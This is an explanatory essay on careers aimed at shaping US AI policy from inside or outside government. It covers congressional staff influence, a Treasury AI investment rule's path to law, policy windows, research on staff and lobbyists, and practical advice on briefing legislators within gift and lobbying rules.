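# Careers aimed at influencing government before transformative AI arrives, and whether to fund them

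## Why seek influence in government, and who holds it there?

Since about 2019, some people who worry about advanced AI have looked for jobs in or near government, because they expect officials to make some of the most important decisions about the technology. They have in mind transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Writers differ on where that threshold lies and when AI will reach it. Many prefer the term artificial general intelligence, which the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours defines in *Working in US AI policy* (2019) as a highly autonomous system that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Either could arrive without the other, because "transformative" refers to AI's effect on the world and "general" to what the system can do.

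The case for these careers starts with the US government's authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over key parts of the supply chain for the chips they use. The government can decide which chips may be exported, what tests a developer must run before releasing a system, and how the armed forces use AI. Senior politicians cover too many subjects to master them all, so they rely on people they know and trust. If one of those people understands AI safety (the work of preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it), they might influence a decision with enormous consequences.

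80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*, adds that carrying out a policy is often harder than devising one. Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 that were aimed mainly at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because illegally made fentanyl had become the bigger problem. An AI law could miss the main problem in the same way, and the people who draft and administer it are well placed to notice.

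This argument is weakest on how much one official can change. In its 2019 guide, as revised in July 2023, 80,000 Hours made a crude estimate by dividing the discretionary federal budget by the roughly 4,000 political appointees, which gave $425 million a year each. (The guide gives that budget as $1.2 trillion, which would make it $300 million; the printed figure fits a budget of $1.7 trillion.) 80,000 Hours considers the result closer to an upper bound, since the method counts the same dollar at several levels of seniority. It also reports that most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it spoke to could name a large good they had done, more often by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a useful one. Nobody had vetted these accounts, and people tend to be able to name successes when asked for them.

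So the case rests on a small chance of a very large effect, which could be bad. The 2026 review warns that an insider may tie AI safety to one political camp, give the impression that someone is managing the risks, or suppress technology that would have done much good. Governments are slow to reverse such mistakes.

### Who decides in Washington

Congress passes laws and controls federal money, and the executive branch carries out the laws. Most of the people who work on the details in either branch have never run for office.

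| Post | What the holder does | What the job depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | Votes, sponsors bills, sits on committees, hires staff | Re-election every two years (House) or six (Senate) |
| Chief of staff | Runs the member's personal office and advises on politics | The member |
| Legislative director | Manages the office's policy work | The member |
| Legislative assistant | Covers a set of subjects, meets outside groups, drafts proposals, recommends votes | The member |
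| Committee staff | Draft and negotiate bills in one field, prepare hearings, question agencies | The chair, or the minority's senior member |
| Party leaders and their staff | Decide which bills reach a vote and settle late disputes | The party's members in that chamber |
| White House staff | Turn the president's priorities into instructions and coordinate agencies | The president for appointees; career staff can stay |
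| Political appointee | Directs a department or an office within it | The current administration |
| Civil servant | Writes and enforces rules, runs programmes, advises appointees | Merit rules, whichever party governs |

A job title gives only a rough idea of the holder's power. People in Washington sometimes describe the personal offices of members of Congress as 535 small businesses, each with its own culture. A junior assistant writes legislation in some and mostly waits for instructions in others. *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours, offers the rule of thumb that, other things equal, a Senate office matters more than a House office, a committee more than a personal office, and the majority party more than the minority. Committees matter more because they rewrite bills, decide whether to move them forward, and have specialised staff. Senate offices matter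 more because the Senate has fewer members and its rules let a single senator stall legislation.

The executive branch has about three million employees, about 2,000 of them in the Executive Office of the President. Few of those 2,000 have the authority to give orders. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, for example, advises the president on AI but controls little money, so it works by persuading agencies that do. The Office of Management and Budget has more direct power because it oversees agencies' budgets and regulations. Among the departments, Commerce is the most obviously important for AI. Its Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests what advanced models can do.

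Presidents can act within days, and their successors can reverse those actions almost as fast. Donald Trump's first administration mainly blacklisted particular Chinese firms, such as Huawei. Joe Biden extended the restrictions to whole categories of advanced chips, and in 2025 Trump rolled back these broad controls. An act of Congress takes far longer to pass but is much harder to repeal.

### From an idea to an enforceable rule

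One AI provision, the limits on American investment in Chinese AI, has gone through almost the whole policymaking process. It owes more to rivalry with China than to worry about AI safety, but many of the same government offices would handle a safety provision.

*Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces the idea of regulating such investment to about 2016, when some members of Congress became concerned that American money and know-how were helping Chinese firms in sensitive industries. Two years later Congress tightened the screening of foreign investment in the United States. Proposals for that law also covered outbound investment, but negotiators in Congress and the executive branch weakened or cut those parts, partly under pressure from business.

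Members responded with rival bills. Some would have required investors to notify the government, while others would have banned investment in key sectors, set up case-by-case review or imposed sanctions on particular entities. During drafting, the text is up to the sponsoring member, the assistant who covers the subject and the lawyers each chamber employs to write bills, and anyone they consult can get it changed with a phone call.

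While the bills competed, Biden issued an executive order in August 2023 telling the Treasury to build a programme, and the Treasury's rule took effect in January 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) that the rule bans some investments in AI, requires notice of others and leaves the rest unrestricted, depending on what the AI system is for and how much computation was used to train it.

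Bills seldom pass on their own, so sponsors try to attach them to a larger bill that Congress feels bound to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. For the fiscal year 2027 bill, for example, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the full committee then considered about 70 amendments from members in a 14-hour session and approved the bill by 44 votes to 12. Every member had a chance to alter or strike the programme during that session.

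It survived, and the House passed the bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 to 206. The Senate had already failed to begin debate, because the motion received 50 votes to 46 and needed 60, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's version.

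The investment limits had passed this stage a year earlier, in the defence bill for 2026, and the last round of negotiation changed them substantially. According to Mondaq's *Changes To The Outbound Investment Rule On The Horizon*, earlier proposals had largely copied the Treasury's technical tests for which investments to ban. The final text dropped those tests and left the specifics to new regulations. It also added an exception for underwriting, which mattered to the capital markets, and covered five countries in addition to China. The text came out over a weekend, with voting possible that same week, so outsiders who first read it then had almost no time to change it, unlike people who had access to the negotiators beforehand. Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2025.

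An authorising law can create a programme and name a sum, but the appropriations committees normally decide what an agency gets to spend. The Act provides $150 million a year for two years for the Treasury, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Hypersonic* (2025). Appropriators set amounts account by account. The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Cole* (2026) lists $287.6 million for the Treasury's departmental offices and $21 million for the fund that supports screening of inbound investment. Appropriators also attach instructions. The spending package that the House cleared in February 2026 by 217 to 214 required the Treasury to report within 270 days on its use of AI in sanctions and anti-money-laundering work (Mondaq, *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package*, 2026).

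Then the Treasury had to write the rule, and the provision changed more at this stage than at any point since 2018. On 22 October 2026 it proposed to drop the computation thresholds and ban covered investment in any Chinese developer of any AI system, regardless of the system's capabilities. Holland & Knight quote the department's reason, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient" to identify advanced models. The Treasury also used a power in the Act to add biotechnology to the programme, according to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the final rule is due by 13 March 2027. Until then, career officials can redraft it, appointees can overrule them, the White House can press for changes and investors can argue for the old thresholds.

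Congress decided that there would be limits, and the Treasury is deciding which AI companies they cover. A person who understood how training computation relates to capability could have been useful in a member's office, in the final negotiation or at the Treasury. Such work is rarely credited to a named person, so it is hard to establish anyone's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person.

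### Policy windows

Outbound limits failed in 2018 and passed in 2025. The political scientist John Kingdon gave a general account of such delays in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people involved in health and transport policy in Washington. He described three processes that run largely independently of one another. Problems come to officials' attention, for example through a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists develop policies, often years before anyone in power wants them. Politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups, changes on its own schedule.

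Most of the time at least one of these is out of step. There may be a problem but no workable proposal, or a good proposal but a majority opposed to it. When all three come together, a policy window opens, and for a short period a policy that was stuck can pass. Someone still has to connect the ready proposal to the current problem, and Kingdon called that person a policy entrepreneur. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere, when the sympathetic official leaves, or when the government does something that looks like an answer, even if it is weak. Some windows open on a schedule, such as the one the defence bill provides every year.

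Most of the work in such a career therefore comes in the years before a policy window opens. The 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours notes that Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened surveillance powers, a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001. New meat-safety laws came four months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* was published. When COVID-19 arrived, officials turned to people who had spent years on biosecurity. Someone who takes up a subject after a crisis has begun will probably be too late to earn officials' trust in this way.

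The examples are persuasive about speed, but much less so about the odds of success. Because all of them end in action, they don't show how often specialists prepare for a policy window that never opens, or that opens for somebody else's proposal.

### Outside, inside or elected

Three routes lead to influence over these decisions, and people often use more than one in a working life.

Advising from outside usually means working at a think tank, which develops policy ideas and presents them to officials, or at an advocacy organisation, which presses for particular policies. Advisers can choose their subject and publish under their own names, but they have little direct part in decisions. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, said that if getting policies implemented is the measure, "most would probably fail most of the time."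 Think tanks are also a route into government, since new administrations recruit from the ones that share their outlook and many junior congressional staff start at think tanks.

People who work inside government see drafts while they can still change them, but they give up much of their freedom. A legislative assistant may have to cover a dozen subjects besides AI, and congressional staff almost always have to pick a party and stay with it. White House staff must advance the administration's policy whatever they privately think of it. Someone motivated by AI safety may spend long stretches on unrelated work.

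A member of Congress can make AI a priority without anyone's permission, and can vote, sponsor bills and hire staff who know the field. But there are only 535 voting seats. Winning one takes money, local standing and luck, and the winner may not get onto the right committee. The 2025 guide mentions running for office only in a note, as an option that might suit someone with an unusually valuable background. Working on someone else's campaign is a more common step, since a winning candidate has staff to hire.

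### How the career advice took shape

Much of the interest in these careers among people concerned with AI risk grew around published guides, which have changed along with AI and politics. The 2019 guide from 80,000 Hours, as revised in 2023, makes a broad appeal to thoughtful Americans to build expertise. It says there is room for perhaps hundreds of them, particularly those who could get into a leading graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. It says a career can start slowly, even in a defence job unrelated to AI. By the time it was revised, Biden was calling for new AI laws and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had launched a framework for them. The guide had also begun to suggest that early jobs should directly involve AI or another emerging technology.

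The November 2025 guide is much more specific about where to work. It names White House offices, federal departments, committees and five states, including California and New York. States were worth including because California had just passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risk. The guide is unenthusiastic about doctorates, and for readers who expect transformative AI soon it favours quicker routes into government, such as the Horizon and TechCongress fellowships, which place people with technical knowledge in government offices.

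By 2026 the advice from 80,000 Hours had become more cautious in places. The organization generally steers newcomers away from starting in a low-level civil service post, because promotion takes so long, and it rates the risk of accidental harm as higher than in most other work on AI governance. But it remains as confident as ever that "even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference," arguing that decision makers defer to congressional staff and agency employees.

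## How much can staff change what a legislature does?

Political scientists have argued for about fifty years over whether congressional staff have much influence of their own. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, recount how John Kingdon, who later described policy windows, changed his mind. In 1973 Kingdon noticed that members' votes closely matched their aides' opinions, but he attributed this mostly to members hiring people who already agreed with them. By 1989 he conceded that staff might influence votes more than he had suggested. Michael Malbin had by then called powerful aides "unelected representatives," after long fieldwork in the 1970s.

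The argument has lasted because an aide who persuades a member looks, from outside, just like an aide whom the member hired for agreeing.

### Why members depend on their staff

Members may spend half their time or more raising money, according to estimates that Montgomery and Nyhan cite, and they still have to take positions on hundreds or thousands of proposals, many of them technical. A House member can hire up to 18 full-time staff to help, and those staff choose much of what the member sees.

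Messages from constituents partly determine what a congressional office works on. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) interviewed 18 senior aides, who described logging every call, email and letter and discussing the most common subjects at weekly meetings with the member. Few voters write in about how to test an AI model, so a subject like that will usually reach the meeting only if an aide raises it.

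When the office needs a position on a bill, the chief of staff or legislative director recommends one based on what the office has heard from constituents, interest groups, think tanks and Congress's own research agencies. Whoever prepares the advice also decides which experts to call and how seriously to take them. Party affects whose information aides value. In a survey by the same researchers, 49% of Democratic aides rated information from unions as very or extremely important to their advice, against 7% of Republican aides. The figures for information from their own party's leaders were 55% and 21%.

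Aides also do most of the drafting and seek support from other members and interest groups. The member approves the aim, but probably has no view on whether companies should report an AI incident within 30 days or 60, or on what counts as an incident. An aide's choice on these details can stand until someone with a reason to object reads the text.

Members who rely heavily on staff can act on their aides' mistakes. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors to estimate public support in their district or state for five policies, then compared their answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. Some 91% of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health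 insurance law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides guessed less accurately if they relied more on business and conservative groups, or if their own opinions differed from their constituents'.

The survey also included a list experiment, a way of asking about things people would rather not admit. Respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them, and some get a list with the sensitive statement added. The difference in the average count between the two lists suggested that about 45% of aides had changed their minds about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution.

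Only 101 people answered, 9.6% of those invited, so these percentages are rough. Respondents resembled senior staff in general, except that more of them worked for Democrats. More seriously, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues did not try to measure whether aides' beliefs changed policy. They found that aides are often wrong about voters and that organised groups may be part of the reason. Someone who takes a staff job out of concern about AI could make a similar mistake by assuming that voters in the district share that concern.

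### What happens when an aide changes offices

Researchers can randomize which offices an advocate contacts, but not which staff work for which members, so the closest they can get to an experiment is to follow aides who move from one member to another.

Montgomery and Nyhan did this with House employment records, analysing the seven Congresses from 1997 to the start of 2011 (each Congress lasts two years). They linked two members if the same senior aide had worked for both during the current Congress or the previous two. Then they asked whether linked members were more alike than their party, seniority, committee posts and other characteristics would predict. Their model was

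y = Xβ + ρWy + ε

where y is each member's score, X holds the members' characteristics and β their effects, W records who shares staff with whom, and ε is everything left over. The number of interest is ρ. If it is zero, members who share staff are no more alike than other members with the same characteristics.

They first applied this to legislative effectiveness, a score based on how many bills a member sponsors, how important those bills are and how far they get. They estimated ρ at 0.043, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.10. If everyone linked to a member scored one point higher, the model would predict a score 0.043 higher for that member. The average score is about 1, so the effect is small.

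For voting records, ρ was 0.028 when Montgomery and Nyhan counted both senior and policy aides, but they detected no effect when they counted senior aides alone. But adding policy aides made the effectiveness result too weak to distinguish from zero. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that senior aides negotiate deals and policy aides advise on votes, which is plausible, but they had not predicted the pattern.

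Even these small effects could come from hiring, if members recruit from offices that already resemble their own. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at pairs of members who would share a senior aide only in a later Congress. An aide can't influence an office before joining it, so any similarity within these pairs must have another cause. The estimate was 0.027, which they could not distinguish from zero, but its interval also included the original 0.043. The 2003–04 Congress is more troubling. It produced by far the strongest effectiveness result, a ρ of 0.193, but the pairs that did not yet share an aide produced 0.215. In that Congress, at least, shared staff look more like a sign of similarity than a cause of it. Montgomery and Nyhan think hiring and influence both play a part.

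Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns*, have a stronger design, because they track an office's output in the quarters around an aide's arrival. They combined House payroll records for 2016 to 2022 with records of bills. The payroll data covered roughly 15,000 personal staff, about 2,800 of whom changed offices. The basic model treats the number of bills from an office in a given quarter as a sum:

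bills = contributions of the aides working there + contribution of the member's office + effect of that quarter + error

If output drops in one office and rises in another when an aide moves between them, the model credits the aide.

Staff accounted for roughly 40% of the gap in the number of bills between offices above and below the median, with estimates of 49% from the simplest method and 37% from a Bayesian one. When an aide changed offices, the difference in output appeared in the quarter the aide arrived. Output showed no trend before the move, so it is unlikely that productive aides were just moving to offices whose output was already rising.

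That 40% is for a whole team. The average aide adds 1.4 bills a quarter, compared with about 14 for the member's office, and a few very productive people raise that average. The fitted curve implies that the median aide adds only about one bill every fifty years, largely because most personal staff do casework, press work or office management. A given person adds three or four times as much in most legislative jobs as in a non-legislative one. A chief of staff adds less than someone in either kind of job, though a count of bills misses most of what a chief of staff does.

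Bills are also a crude measure of influence. Kao and Ji count every bill that a member co-sponsored from the day it was introduced, and an office can sign on to a bill that someone else wrote. Most bills die in committee. With the simplest method, the staff share fell to between 20% and 25% for bills that left committee or passed the House, and rose to about 40% for those that became law. Their other methods mostly put it at 40% or more at every stage. These results don't prove that aides helped the bills pass, since an office with its name on more bills will tend to have more of them pass. The model's estimate of an aide's effect also includes the effect of anything that follows them from job to job, such as a lobbyist who supplies draft bills.

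The two studies seem to conflict on whether an aide's influence on an office lasts after the aide leaves. Montgomery and Nyhan assume that it does, which is partly why they expect an aide's old and new offices to resemble each other. Kao and Ji found that an aide's effect on bills disappeared in the quarter the aide left. Aides may affect votes and bills differently, but Kao and Ji's finding makes it more likely that the similarities Montgomery and Nyhan found came from hiring, or from aides keeping in touch with their former offices.

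Kao and Ji also looked at what the bills contained. On the usual left–right scale, members accounted for 70% of the differences between offices. Within each party, staff seemed to pull bills towards the centre, but this effect nearly vanished when the researchers used another method to place bills on the scale. But staff accounted for 78% of the differences on the second dimension, a statistical summary of voting patterns that left and right don't explain.

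Nobody is sure what that second dimension represents, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the common-sense idea that aides can have more influence on questions where the parties have not taken sides. Kao and Ji connect it to the economist Robin Hanson's image of policy as a tug of war, in which someone who pulls the rope sideways meets little resistance. Work on AI safety would benefit from this only as long as it does not become a partisan issue.

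### What clients pay former aides for

Many aides become lobbyists, and the amount clients pay them is some guide to the value of what they offer. Lobbying firms must report their revenue from each client and name the lobbyists who did the work.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used these reports to measure how former aides' revenue changed when the politician they had worked for left Congress. The departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about policy and procedure, so a sudden fall in revenue should reflect the lost connection. Revenue fell immediately for lobbyists who had worked for a senator, and it stayed lower. The average fall was 24%, which the paper estimates at about $182,000 a year for the median former aide.

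This estimate comes from only 88 lobbyists whose senator left between 1998 and 2008. In the simplest comparison, a link to a serving House member added 8% to a lobbyist's revenue, which could have been chance. Revenue fell substantially when the departing politician had served on Senate Finance, Senate Appropriations or House Ways and Means, which control taxes and spending. The researchers detected no fall for politicians outside these committees.

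Lobbying clients also pay for connections to congressional aides. McCrain (2018), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections*, matched lobbying reports to employment histories and found that former aides are more valuable as lobbyists mostly because of their connections to former co-workers still in Congress. These payments suggest that aides control something clients want, but control over who gets a meeting would be enough to explain them, even if the meetings changed no one's mind.

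Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know*, directly compared the value of lobbyists' contacts with that of their expertise. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to switch to the new committee's subject, whereas an expert would have stayed with the old one. They also found a group of specialists whom politicians of both parties listened to, but lobbyists earned a premium for their connections more consistently than for their expertise. An AI specialist would do well to have both, since a contact's value can disappear at the next election.

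Lobbying firms also gain when their employees move into government. Egerod and McCrain found that when a lobbyist leaves a firm for government, the firm's revenue rises by 36%, or roughly $320,000 a year, and that connections to congressional offices are worth more than connections to agencies. An AI safety organisation whose employee moves to Congress may gain similarly, because its remaining staff know someone there who will take their call.

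These studies show that access has a market price, but not that it changes laws. Clients may be paying for early news of a committee's plans, or for a meeting that has no effect. A firm that could not stop a bill may still want to show its board that it tried.

### What holds staff back

Members hire, promote and dismiss their aides, and they tend to give important work to those who have proved loyal. An aide who keeps pushing a cause the member does not share will soon have less to do, however able the aide is. Kao and Ji estimate that strong staff are also poor substitutes for a strong member, and that an excellent team with an ineffective member produces less than a balanced pairing would.

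Once a bill leaves a member's office, committee staff and party leaders take over, which is why 80,000 Hours favours committee jobs. But the evidence about individual committee aides is thin. Montgomery and Nyhan left them out because they could not link most of them to particular members, and Kao and Ji studied only personal staff. Kao and Ji do cite work by Emily Cottle Ommundsen showing that committees with more experienced staff produce more legislation, but this is a correlation, and productive committees may find it easier to keep good staff.

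Turnover limits what one staffer can see through to completion. The average House aide in Kao and Ji's data earned just under $45,000 a year and worked in Congress for a little over two years. The idea of limiting American investment in China took about nine years to become law, roughly the combined tenure of four such aides. Roll Call's *Book Explores How Lobbyists Fill a Void in Congress* (2017) reported that even among legislative directors, who are senior staff, half had held the post for less than three years.

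Congress has also cut its own capacity. Committee staff shrank in the 1990s, and LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) described falling staff numbers in both chambers over the previous decade. Thin staffing gives an aide who knows AI well more influence, because few colleagues can challenge what that person writes, but it also helps lobbyists. "I can run circles around you guys," Meredith McGehee, a public-interest lobbyist with three decades in Washington, told a room of congressional aides in 2017.

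It is less clear that experience would fix this. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) found, according to Kao and Ji, that experienced staff helped new members and committee chairs but did little for the average member. Kao and Ji themselves detected no gain in an aide's output from more years in Congress, and they found that the most productive aides left soonest. This is mildly encouraging for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years, because aides seem to affect bills as soon as they arrive.

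Replacement is the hardest of these limits to measure. If one applicant turns the job down, the office hires another, who will probably write about as many bills. Offices seem to choose with some care. When Kao and Ji checked roughly 10 million possible swaps of legislative aides between offices, they found only 897 that would have left both offices better off, though the exact number depends on an assumption about what a bill is worth. An AI specialist's counterfactual impact must therefore come from doing something the other applicant would not have done, such as noticing that a definition leaves out the most capable models. None of these studies measures that kind of impact, because they count bills, votes and revenue, which a better definition doesn't change.

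### Decisions within an aide's reach

Aides are most likely to influence decisions that the member can make alone and has no fixed view on. These include which AI bills to introduce or co-sponsor, what to ask an agency head at a hearing, which researcher to invite for a briefing and how to word an amendment. The evidence of influence is strongest for introducing bills, though few of those become law. For wording, the evidence is mostly that aides do the drafting, which is good reason to think they matter but doesn't show how much.

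An aide is much less likely to change a vote that divides the parties. Party, district and a few personal characteristics explain around 90% of the differences in members' voting records, and the effect that Montgomery and Nyhan attribute to shared staff is tiny by comparison. An aide in an ordinary personal office also cannot make party leaders schedule a vote, or keep a provision in the annual defence bill once final negotiations begin.

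A few aides do take part in those negotiations. Rohit Kumar was deputy chief of staff to Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate leader, until 2013. When he left, McConnell told the Senate that three major deals with Joe Biden, then vice president, could not have happened without Kumar. People exaggerate in farewell speeches, but Kumar clearly had influence on a scale that few legislative assistants will have. He had also worked for two earlier Republican Senate leaders, and McConnell wanted the deals.

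80,000 Hours is therefore right that a fairly junior person *can* make a big difference, but this is unusual, even in a legislative job. A legislative assistant who cares about AI safety would more typically contribute to a handful of bills that fail, some sharper questions at hearings and perhaps one provision that ends up in a larger law. The odds are better if the member already cares about the subject and sits on a relevant committee, so the choice of office may matter as much as anything the aide does there.

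## How does an outsider build a working relationship with a legislator's office?

An aide who covers a dozen subjects has to learn about AI from somebody, and that can be an outsider. Outsiders usually build the relationship by picking a few offices that matter, finding the aide who handles AI, meeting for half an hour, asking for one thing and then staying useful for months or years. Much of the published advice comes from surveys of congressional staff and from trade associations. Two people have also written detailed accounts of doing this work on AI risk: Akash Wasil, who met congressional aides in 2023, and Leticia García Martínez, who leads the campaign group ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians.

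### Choosing an office and getting a meeting

An outsider first needs to find out which committee will handle the subject. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields. The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Anyone who wanted to advance or block those bills would have started with the members of the two committees and their staff.

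The bills expire with this Congress in January, and the committee chairs are about to change because Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for themselves. Some of the best people to meet in December 2026 are therefore Democratic committee aides, who will be drafting for the majority within weeks.

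A local connection can matter more than expertise in getting a meeting. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises both congressional offices and the people who contact them, one House scheduler said the main factor was whether the group included a constituent (Roll Call, *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts*, 2014). In the foundation's 2015 survey, 94% of staff thought visits from constituents would have at least some influence on an undecided member (Congressional Management Foundation, 2017). According to slides from a training session for the conservation group WWF, 54% of staff said such visits had a lot of influence, compared with 7% for a lobbyist's visit.

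Staff would rather say they listen to voters than to lobbyists, so the 7% is probably too low, and randomised trials are better evidence on whether contact changes votes. Still, an AI safety group should bring somebody from the district if it can, perhaps a computer scientist from a local university.

Knowing what a member has already done on AI also helps. Past bills and questions at hearings are public, and in Britain anyone can search Hansard, the official record of debates, by keyword. But an outsider can spend too long on this. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that starting with parliamentarians who already followed AI was slow and reached few people, and that cold emails worked better than expected.

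In a personal office, the right contact is usually the legislative assistant who covers technology, and the front desk will normally give callers that person's name. Requests to meet the member go to a scheduler instead. The Congressional Management Foundation reports that 93% of House schedulers want these requests two to four weeks before the meeting.

The first email can be very short. Wasil sent technology aides across Congress a few lines explaining what the Center for AI Safety was and that Wasil was helping it respond to a government consultation on AI. Many aides replied, according to Wasil's account in Orpheus and hath's dialogue *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, where Wasil uses the name Orpheus. If nobody answers, it is normal to write again. García Martínez followed up relentlessly, and some parliamentarians were grateful for the reminder.

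### The meeting and the request

Wasil usually met one aide, at the member's office or on Zoom, and began by asking whether the aide had questions. Most aides wanted Wasil to start, so Wasil would describe the security risks from advanced AI, outline a few ideas for regulation and then stop. Some aides asked about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

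Trade associations give their members similar advice, whatever the subject. NABH's *Members of Congress Want to Hear from YOU* (2019), written for people who work in mental health care, tells visitors to raise one issue, treat the aide with as much respect as the member of Congress, carry on if the member walks in halfway through, and never discuss elections or campaign support.

Explanations of AI have to start at a more basic level than most specialists expect. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians in the first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would step in. García Martínez suggests answering such beliefs with a question, such as whether boards always manage to prevent harm. The argument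 also has to be simple enough to repeat, because a legislator who takes a position will have to defend it to colleagues and voters without the adviser's help.

The outsider then makes a request. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A good answer is something the office can do by itself, such as co-sponsoring a bill. Aides often asked Wasil for draft legislation, and Wasil had none to give them. A page of bill text gives the aide something to correct, and to write it the adviser has to decide which parts are essential and which the office can bargain away.

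Staff also prefer short documents. In the Congressional Management Foundation's survey, 94% of House chiefs of staff said a summary of one or two pages was helpful, and only 18% said the same of a document of five pages or more. Even so, in an earlier survey covered by Roll Call (2013), only about a third of House staff found most of the material that groups leave behind helpful. AGU, the American Geophysical Union, advises scientists to write a page that makes sense to somebody who knows nothing about the subject. This is sensible because the aide may hand it to a colleague. Wasil's consultation response ran to more than 20 pages. Halfway through the trip, Wasil began bringing a one-page summary, and regretted not bringing it and business cards from the start. The AI safety briefing in Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* is four pages long, which is still twice the length that staff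 prefer.

An aide also needs to know who will object to a proposal and why. The member will hear from those opponents anyway, and an adviser who never mentioned them will look ignorant or dishonest.

Outsiders usually reach a senator through these same aides, who choose much of what the senator sees and often sit in on the meeting. An outsider who tries to bypass them may annoy the person the senator will ask for advice afterwards.

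### Becoming someone the office calls

After the meeting, the adviser should promptly answer any questions left open. According to Associations Now (2014), a magazine for people who run associations, 86% of staff found a follow-up email with attachments helpful, but they also complained about the "pen pal" who writes too often. Wasil wrote to everyone once the consultation response was finished, and sent personal notes to the aides who had shown the most interest.

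Aides are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so Wasil and García Martínez both look for signs of interest that take some effort, such as sending a draft for comment, introducing a colleague or asking another question a month later. García Martínez tries to end every meeting by asking who else might be interested.

An office will eventually call an adviser unprompted if that is the quickest way to get a reliable answer. Advisers need some knowledge for this, but often only of basic facts. In December 2024, an advocate from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, met with at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Advisers also need restraint, and García Martínez recommends that they admit when a question is outside their expertise, say how certain they are, and give every party the same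 message, because parliamentarians compare what they are told.

The relationship is partly an ordinary social one. García Martínez once declined an MP's offer of coffee because the queue was long and time was short. A colleague accepted, and later explained that people who rush through their talking points seem to want only a signature.

### Gifts, registration and charity law

US House and Senate rules generally let members and staff accept a gift only if it is worth less than $50 and gifts from that source total less than $100 a year. The allowance doesn't cover gifts from registered lobbyists or organisations that employ them. Coffee or snacks that aren't part of a meal are normally fine from anyone, but lunch may not be. Tying a request to a campaign contribution can be a crime, which is another reason to keep elections out of the conversation.

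Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an employee counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for the employer on lobbying, including preparation, over three months. The employer must register if it has such an employee and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. So a full-time advocate will usually have to appear on a public register, but a researcher who visits Congress twice a year will not. Testifying at a hearing doesn't count as a lobbying contact.

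American charities face a separate limit, and tax law defines lobbying more narrowly. Asking a member to vote for a particular bill is lobbying, but telling an aide how AI models can deceive their developers is not. By default, a charity must meet the vague test that lobbying not be a "substantial part" of what it does. Most charities can choose a spending limit instead: 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going toward urging the public to contact legislators.

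Charities may not support or oppose candidates at all. An organisation can avoid these limits on lobbying spending by setting itself up as a social welfare group, but its donors then lose their tax deduction. Private foundations, which fund much AI safety work, pay a heavy tax if they lobby or earmark a grant for lobbying.

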